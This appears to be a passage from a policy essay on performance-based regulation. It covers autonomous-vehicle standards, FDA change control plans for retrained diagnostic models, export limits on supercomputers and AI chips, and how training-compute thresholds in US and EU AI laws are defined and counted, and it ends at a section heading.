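NHTSA is also writing new design rules. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that the agency's lighting proposal of October 23, 2026 includes specifications for cyan lights on automated vehicles. There is a good case for a design rule here, because a signal is useful only if other road users recognize it, and they will learn it faster if every manufacturer uses the same color.

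### What the driver used to provide

Developers complain that the old standards make them install useless or even dangerous equipment. For example, a passenger in a driverless car could step on a brake pedal by accident and interfere with the driving system. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called such requirements "pointless barriers to innovative designs" in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

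Safety advocates mostly worry about whether driving software will brake when it should, rather than about the pedal. The braking test has never measured whether a driver notices a child in the road. It didn't need to when all drivers were human, because states license drivers and can take bad ones off the road. A car driven by software can pass every braking test and still fail to brake for the child. NHTSA accepts that the ability to brake and behavior in traffic are separate matters. It says that its proposal ensures that vehicles can stop when commanded, and that it is developing separate requirements for how they behave in traffic. For now, it relies on its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

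In its decision on Zoox, the agency wrote that no federal performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the driverless-car company Cruise, told Axios that the decision would help Tesla certify the Cybercab. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, saw "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment before anyone had shown that the vehicles were safe.

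In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program under which companies would report on their driving systems and could receive exemptions in return. Industry groups objected that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of participating. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit group, wanted the program to be mandatory. Because NHTSA expected few companies to join, it withdrew AV STEP in June 2026, on the same day it announced the brake proposal.

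The developers are right about the pedal, since requiring one does nothing to improve a company's software. But because the outdated standards meant Zoox needed an exemption, NHTSA could attach conditions to how its vehicles operate. Once the standards change, exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If so, NHTSA would lose that means of supervision, possibly before it has a driving test to replace it.

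NHTSA used to set those conditions once, for the life of the vehicle, but it found this "often impractical" for driving systems, whose abilities can change greatly through software updates. Zoox's exemption therefore comes with an "operational authorization", which NHTSA can replace as the system matures. Medical regulators have handled the same problem differently.

### Medical software that is retrained

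The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before companies may sell them. For a moderate-risk device, the manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A high-risk device needs approval based on its own evidence. In both cases, the decision applies to the version the FDA reviewed. If the manufacturer of a moderate-risk device later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must normally file a new submission. Similar rules apply to high-risk devices.

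This works well for an infusion pump, whose design may stay the same for years. But the developer of a diagnostic model can retrain it whenever new images become available. Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, which makes it hard to rule out a significant effect.

Developers complain that they must either file repeatedly or leave hospitals with a worse model than the one they have ready. The FDA aims to decide on a typical moderate-risk submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Preparing the submission takes even longer. A company that retrained its model every three months could have a submission under review almost all the time.

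The regulator replies that a newer model is not always better, because retraining can make a model worse for some patients even as its average performance improves. The old rule guaranteed that the hospital was using the version of the software that someone had tested, and a more flexible rule has to preserve that guarantee in some form.

The FDA proposed an answer in 2019, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. In February 2020 the agency authorized heart ultrasound software with such a plan. Congress gave the idea an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change consistent with an authorized plan. The FDA finalized guidance on plans for AI software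 in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan works as follows:

1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new hospitals.
2. It writes a protocol for them. This sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what scores a new version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.
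4. The FDA reviews these documents as part of the marketing submission. If it authorizes the device, the plan becomes part of the authorization.
5. When the manufacturer makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the results and releases it. If it fails, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.
6. For any other change, the ordinary rules apply. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

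Congress kept the version the FDA reviewed as a fixed reference point. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A competitor seeking clearance by comparison must compare its product with that reviewed version, not a later update.

### One model and three updates

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on new images of adults. The company must test each new version on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, 800 from fixed machines and 200 from the portable machines that hospitals use for very sick patients. The overall detection rate may not fall below that of the version the FDA cleared, and the rate for either type of machine may not fall more than two percentage points below it. The company also tests each version on a separate set of X-rays of healthy lungs, where false alarms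 may not increase.

| Version | Found, fixed machines | Found, portable machines | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| First retraining | 760 of 800 (95%) | 156 of 200 (78%) | 916 (91.6%) |
| Second retraining | 752 of 800 (94%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 936 (93.6%) |

The first retrained version finds more collapsed lungs overall but misses many more on X-rays from portable machines, so the company is not allowed to release it. The company adds more portable X-rays to the training data and retrains the software. The second version passes, with no rise in false alarms. The company updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed and releases it without a new submission.

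The company then trains a third version that also reads children's X-rays. Even if this version scores 99 percent, the plan does not cover it, because the plan and its test images were for adults only. The company has to file a new submission with evidence from children.

Comparing each update with the cleared version catches declines that build up over several updates. If the company had to compare each update only with the previous one, the rate for portable machines could fall two points at a time, from 90 to 80 percent after five updates, and every update would pass.

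Developers can object that a plan requires them to predict their own research. If this company's plan covers only retraining, it does not cover a switch to a better type of neural network, even one that would pass the same tests. But the FDA cannot judge a change in advance unless the plan is specific, and permission for "any improvement" would let the manufacturer decide what counts as an improvement. Plans work least well for products that rely on another company's general-purpose model, because the device manufacturer may not control when or how that model changes.

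### Performance rules need a trusted test

A performance rule works only if people trust the test, whereas an inspector can check a design rule by looking for a required part, such as a pedal. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court reviewed NHTSA's requirement that cars protect people in the front seats automatically, without their having to fasten a belt. The court accepted the aim but found the specification for the crash-test dummy too loose to give consistent results. It delayed the requirement until NHTSA had issued a better specification.

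Repeatable results are not enough if a company can keep trying until it passes. Suppose a bad version of the X-ray model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A change plan therefore needs test images that the developers have not trained on, and a limit on how often the developers can use those images.

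Driving is harder to test than braking or reading X-rays. NHTSA has begun work on a rule that would assess driving systems with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the list of planned regulations published by OMB, the White House budget office. Repeatable tests need fixed scenarios, and developers can tune a system to scenarios they know in advance. Real roads also produce situations that no list includes. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on the first such standards. Zoox's exemption will run out about a year before the consortium is due to finish.

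## Computer performance limits in export law, from supercomputers to AI chips

US export law has the longest record of a performance test going out of date. Since 1991 the Commerce Department has used a calculated speed to decide which computers need an export license. Officials set the early limits to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programs, and since 2022 similar limits have restricted sales of AI chips to China. These limits apply to hardware speed, in operations per second, whereas thresholds for training models apply to total operations.

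### How the government measured a supercomputer

The original measure was composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated it from a machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task. They worked out how many operations each processor could complete per second under ideal conditions, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, and combined the results for all the processors. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, while one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, a higher score meant greater raw speed but did not show how well a machine would run a given application.

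In 1992 the Commerce Department set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. In 1996 it replaced the single threshold with different limits for different groups of countries (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). For a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, exporters needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. By late 1997 many personal computers, and perhaps most, exceeded the 1992 threshold, according to testimony from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that ran the controls.

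### The 1997 statute

This arrangement relied on knowing who the buyer was. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement, and a Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) reports that such cases prompted Congress to tighten the rules. President Clinton signed the changes in November 1997, despite two earlier veto threats.

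In section 1211, reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before exporting a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to one of the listed countries. Commerce passed the notice on to other departments, including Defense, Energy and State. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

The President could change the number only after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold computers of that speed, every potential military use of them, and the effect of those uses on US national security. The new number took effect after a waiting period, originally 180 days and later 60.

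The administration opposed the law. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", although the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* cites testimony that the rule would apply to only about two exports a week. The Bureau of Export Administration's warning that the limit might soon cover video games proved more accurate. A dime-sized chip could already run at 1,300 MTOPS, and the Bureau expected laptops to reach 2,000 MTOPS within a year.

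In 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded the performance limit and came under the export restrictions. Apple marketed it as a "Personal Supercomputer". Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine.

### From 2,000 to 190,000 in just over four years

The table lists the MTOPS limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia beside the speeds of ordinary chips and computers. Until 2001, the level at which exporters had to give notice changed later than the license limit because the statute's waiting period applied only to the notice level.

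| Announced | License needed above | Notice needed above | New notice level in effect | Ordinary hardware at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 7,000 (since 1996) | 2,000 | Set by the statute | Fast single chip: 1,300 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 | Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 | Intel chips expected that year: over 5,000 |
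| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 | Fastest mass-market chip: 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 | New chip expected in late 2000: 6,100 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 | Single Itanium chip: 6,500 |

The waiting period was long compared with the time a notice level stayed in force. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), the notice level of 28,000 took effect on February 26, 2001. The level of 85,000 replaced it 22 days later.

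Ordinary chips became about five times as fast over the period, but the license limit rose 27-fold because officials stopped comparing it with desktop computers and began comparing it with multiprocessor servers. They chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. They chose 190,000 MTOPS because that was roughly the speed of a server with 32 Itanium chips.

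Those servers were not on general sale. The President's report named ten companies that would sell them by early 2002, but when auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no market for such a powerful machine and the software for it did not exist. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study of its own.

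A limit can become too low or too high as it goes out of date. In 1997 the export limit was about to cover laptops, and by 2002 it was above the performance of nearly every computer on the market. The statute required a justification for each increase, but the auditors found every justification they reviewed inadequate, and the increases took effect anyway. Congress had required a report and a delay but had not given anyone the job of rejecting a poor report.

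### What the number was supposed to measure

The officials who prepared the 2002 increase told the auditors that the market and the government's ability to control sales, rather than military uses, had determined the figure. This is a defensible way to set an export limit, since refusing to sell a computer achieves little if the buyer can get the same one from Taiwan. But a computer does not become less useful for designing weapons when more companies sell it. When officials raise a limit for this reason, they concede that the control no longer works at the old level, but they do not tell Congress whether the computers are harmless.

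It was also hard to find a speed at which computers became dangerous. The Bureau of Export Administration argued in 1997 that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. But a 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Another study, which the government commissioned in 1998, identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report on the August 2000 increase discussed 22 such applications.

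By 2002, machines at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Such a limit cannot keep militarily useful computers from anyone, although it may still protect a lead in the most demanding work.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could get around even an accurate limit on single machines by linking smaller ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole export control system ineffective for this reason. Engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the software was widely available. An Indian research center on a US list of suspect buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

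Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and running one took a lot of manual work. Some problems also cannot be split into parts that separate computers can work on at the same time. A Defense Department analysis concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone supercomputer, while the State Department maintained that clusters had made effective control impossible.

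GAO itself shifted its emphasis. In 2002 it criticized the higher limit partly because the limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. The two criticisms are compatible, because a control on single machines could still hold back work that clusters did badly, though not work they did well.

The law measured each machine separately, but the military value depended on all the machines a buyer could connect, so changing the performance limit would not have solved the problem. The auditors collected a dozen ideas for repairing the system, including counting processors, restricting the equipment that links computers, and rating a machine by the number of processors it could hold instead of the number installed at sale. Some industry representatives warned that designers could get around any benchmark once the government chose it.

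### Adjusted peak performance

MTOPS had also become a poor measure of a single machine. The score depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and ignored how fast the chip could fetch data from memory. It included operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to perform in bulk for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate a cheap machine's ability to do scientific work by up to a factor of two. But the formula arguably understated the performance of specialized vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were of more concern to the military.

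In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export control. Replacing it took more than ten years, partly because Congress had written both the measure and the numerical limit into the statute. In 2002, the Commerce Secretary told the auditors that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law.

The government eventually replaced MTOPS without amending section 1211, which still refers to it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new measure in December 2005. President Bush then adopted it by sending Congress the report that the statute requires for a new performance threshold.

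The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, giving a figure in weighted teraflops. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau described the 0.3 weighting as a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared on typical work. The test had become technology-specific, because one computer could be over the limit and another with the same peak rate under it if they used different types of processor.

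The new formula was simpler and better at separating specialized machines from ordinary ones, but choosing the threshold was as difficult as before. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials could not show the auditors how they had arrived at 0.75. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license under the new threshold. The Defense Department answered that computing changed too fast for anyone to list every military use, and that such machines lasted only three to six years. The auditors replied that a computer the US government considers obsolete may still have military value to another country.

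Even with a better measure, the limit went out of date. The government raised it again in 2016, after another report to Congress, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### The first limits on AI chips

The 2006 formula counted only operations on long numbers. This excluded the short operations that had distorted the old measure of scientific computing, but it also left out most of the arithmetic that AI chips do. Neural networks tolerate small rounding errors, so their developers train and run them largely on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process much faster.

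On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a separate test for AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- its processing rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions

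Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed on numbers of a different length. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. On 16-bit numbers it performs 312 trillion, and 312 × 16 is also 4,992. Its connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the A100 met both conditions.

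The second condition dealt with the clustering problem directly. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow connection leaves them waiting for data.

But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed to meet one of them. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing speed unchanged. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in much the same way and sold it as the H800.

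Good engineers could work around the slower connection. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software written to make the most of the limited connection. V3 was among the best openly available models of its time. The chips the rule allowed were therefore good enough for the kind of work it was supposed to hinder, though one model is not enough to tell how much further DeepSeek would have got with unrestricted chips.

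### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection speed from the test. It kept the 4,800 figure and gave the quantity a name, total processing performance. The formal definition is

2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

The 2 is there because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's figure of 624 trillion already includes both, so the A100's score is still 4,992. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data with many zeros, but the rule excludes it.

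The Bureau added a second quantity, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The area includes only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.04.

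A data-center chip needs a license if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests, but it exceeds the 4,800 limit by only about 4 percent and the density limit by only about 2 percent. The A800 has the same processor, so it was now covered too.

The density condition targets buyers who would combine several small chips. If a company cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a license. Cutting the design into four would lower each chip's score to 1,248 and avoid the rule, but it would require more connections between chips and make the work slower.

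The rule also has a lower band, for data-center chips with either a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. When the rule took effect, exporters could use an exception for chips in this band if they notified the government first.

Ordinary progress also brought graphics cards for video games within the scope of the controls. The rule exempts most chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, but not those that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, scores about 5,285. The company brought out a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700. An earlier performance limit had covered another consumer product, the Power Mac, 24 years before.

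### The dispute over memory bandwidth

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay under the export limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had already prepared such a chip, the H20, which uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of its processing capacity switched off. The H20 scores 2,368, just under the lower band's starting point of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9.

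| | H100 | H20 | Limit in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 4,800, or 2,400 for the lower band |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 5.92, or 3.2 for smaller chips in the lower band |
| Connection to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | None |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | None |

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's capability on the two quantities in the rule, but it matches or exceeds the H100 on the two left out of the rule. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, matters most when a finished model is answering questions.

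A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip typically has to read all of the model's weights. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, and serves a single user, the H20 can read those 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, which limits them to that many tokens a second. Calculating each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H20's processor could do this more than 2,000 times a second, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, and the capacity that Nvidia switched off would have made little difference to its speed.

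The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everyone. The H100 is also far better at training and at reading long documents, where processing speed matters more. But newer reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before answering, and developers use large amounts of such output in reinforcement learning. As AI work shifted toward generating long outputs, a limit on processing speed covered less of what made a chip valuable.

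In December 2024 the Bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. In April 2025, about a year after the H20 went on sale, the Bureau told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two.

In July 2025 the government began to relax its controls, telling Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20. In December President Trump announced that the company could sell China the much faster H200, and a rule set out the terms in January 2026. The rule kept the 2023 test for deciding which chips need a license. But for chips that scored below 21,000 in total processing performance and had less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, it ended the presumption that the government would refuse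 a license for China. Officials would instead consider those applications case by case, with conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers.

The H200 scores 15,832 and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it qualifies for this review. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both figures. The 2026 rule also avoids the mistake in the 2022 test, which let a manufacturer escape the limits by reducing either of two quantities. To qualify for the easier review, a chip has to stay under both of the 2026 limits.

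### Progress and redesign need different corrections

Laptops approached 2,000 MTOPS in 1997 because all chips were getting faster, not because their makers were trying to get around the export rules. The remedy is to revise the limit on a schedule or link it to something that moves with the market. GAO recorded several such proposals in 2000. One would have required licenses only for computers fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. Another would have had the Commerce Department identify newly mass-produced chips every six months and set the limit at a multiple of their speed.

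One official objected that an index based on sales would have no connection to national security. The objection matters even more for AI chips. If the aim is to restrict a rival's computing power, a fixed limit may be working as intended even as it falls further behind the best US chips each year. It fails when the rival can make or buy equivalent chips elsewhere, so officials would need to track the rival's access to such chips. A limit that rose automatically with Nvidia's products would undo the restriction. The gaming card is a separate problem, which the government could address with a narrower exemption.

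Revising the numerical limits does little to control chips like the A800 and the H20, because Nvidia built both to fit the limits and would have built different chips to fit different ones. If the 2,400 limit had been lowered to 2,000, for example, Nvidia would only have had to switch off a little more of the H20's processor, and could have left its memory unchanged. To control such chips, the regulator has to measure the quantity that the manufacturer preserved as well, and write the rule so that reducing one quantity is not enough to escape it.

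Speed matters too, because Nvidia can produce a less powerful version of a chip it already makes by disabling parts of it. The A800 appeared about a month after the first rule, and the Bureau took a year to respond to it and about 17 months to respond to the H20. Restricting a product by letter can shorten that delay because it does not require a new general rule, but it removes much of the certainty that makes a numerical limit attractive to companies. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, and when the letter arrived it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

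## Training compute as a legal definition, and how it is counted

Laws on AI models usually use training compute as their measure, while export rules use a chip's speed. In late 2023 the United States settled on a figure of 10^26 operations and the EU on 10^25, and several US states have since copied the American figure. To apply these figures, a developer has to decide which operations to count, and some of the laws give very little help with that.

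### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these partly by capability. A model had to be useful in a wide range of contexts and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. It also had to be trained on broad data and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are mostly the model's weights.

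A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it had to report. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because these models are much smaller than chatbots and the general threshold would have missed practically all of them.

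President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but its wording survives in state law.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to one that does. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's SB 53 allows neither, so whether it covers a model depends only on the amount of training compute.

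Neither the order nor the Act explains how its threshold was chosen. In December 2023 the Commission said that the EU threshold of 10^25 captured the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The American threshold of 10^26 was above every model then on the market. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted around 20 models over the EU threshold at the end of 2024 and none known to be over the American one.

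The two thresholds also differed in cost. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million with 50 percent added for bugs and failed runs. Reaching 10^25 would cost a tenth as much. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

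### How the American figure spread

California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 used the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations and also required that the training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 dropped the cost condition a year later. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold worded as in the executive order. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Earlier versions of the bill also covered foundation models below the threshold, but lawmakers removed that coverage to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

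New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally covered models that met two conditions: 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered a smaller model trained on the output of such a model, a method called distillation, if the smaller model cost more than $5 million to train. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending text from the New York State Legislature repeats California's definition of a frontier model and has no rule on distillation.

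Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as largely modeled on the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's threshold as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the executive order used. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced a federal draft in June. The draft's definition of a frontier model largely matches those of the states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

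| Law | Line for training compute | Further condition for the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None in the interim test | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | General-purpose model; developer can rebut | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Foundation model | In force since January 2026 |
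| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million, with a separate rule for distilled models | Replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Foundation model | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Not a separate cost test | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Foundation model | Discussion draft |

The agreement among the American laws is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because the states copied a figure that the White House had chosen as a stopgap. Each copy made it more convenient for the next legislature to use the same figure. Companies benefit because they can use the same calculation in every state.

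New York's original cost condition counted only the computing in the final training run, priced at average published cloud rates. At Clark's $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model that had just passed the first condition would have failed the cost condition. The gap between the two conditions would have grown as computing became cheaper.

### Counting from the model's design

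There are two common ways to estimate training compute, and European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accepts either. One starts from the model's design. As when a finished model answers a question, predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter. In training, the software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore about

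6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not trigger any obligations under SB 53.

The formula also shows why the executive order's clause about tens of billions of parameters made little difference to language models. A model with 5 billion parameters would have to train on more than 3,000 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The largest data set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens.

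### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose the developer of the same model used 16,000 H100 chips for 66 days at 40 percent utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

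Developers can easily put the wrong peak speed into this formula. Clark points out that Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is the doubled rate for data with many zeros. Training generally can't use that rate, so the right figure is half as large, but the data sheet doesn't explain this. A developer who used the advertised rate would report twice the true count.

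Utilization can also mislead, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If the software repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more. The Commission lets developers exclude the repeated work. SB 53 doesn't mention it, so a Californian developer that counted every operation its chips performed could get a noticeably higher total than one that used the formula.

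### Short numbers and sparse models

Export law weights operations by the bit length of the numbers, but the Commission counts them all equally. Training the same model on the same data therefore counts the same at 8 bits as at 16. But an H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits, so a developer using the hardware method has to use the peak speed for the precision it trained at. If it trained partly at each precision, it has to calculate each part separately.

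The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic could in principle argue that those operations do not count under the AI Act. The difference matters little as long as developers train nearly all large models with floating-point arithmetic.

Sparse models are a more common source of error. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. Many recent models use a sparse "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a few of many specialized blocks. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 for the parameters in use, which is well under the EU's threshold, but 6.0 × 10^25 for all the parameters, which is well over it.

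The lower figure is correct because the computers never performed the other operations. The Commission presents the formula as an approximation for dense language models only. For other designs, its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

The Commission asks developers to estimate training compute to within 30 percent, in their best judgment, so a developer who reported 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have a model whose true total was slightly over 10^25. SB 53 sets no method for counting compute and no margin of error.

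Developers also have to estimate training compute before they can measure it. The Commission expects them to forecast the total before the main training run starts and, if the forecast exceeds the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Companies can make these estimates because they reserve chips long in advance.

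### What goes into the total

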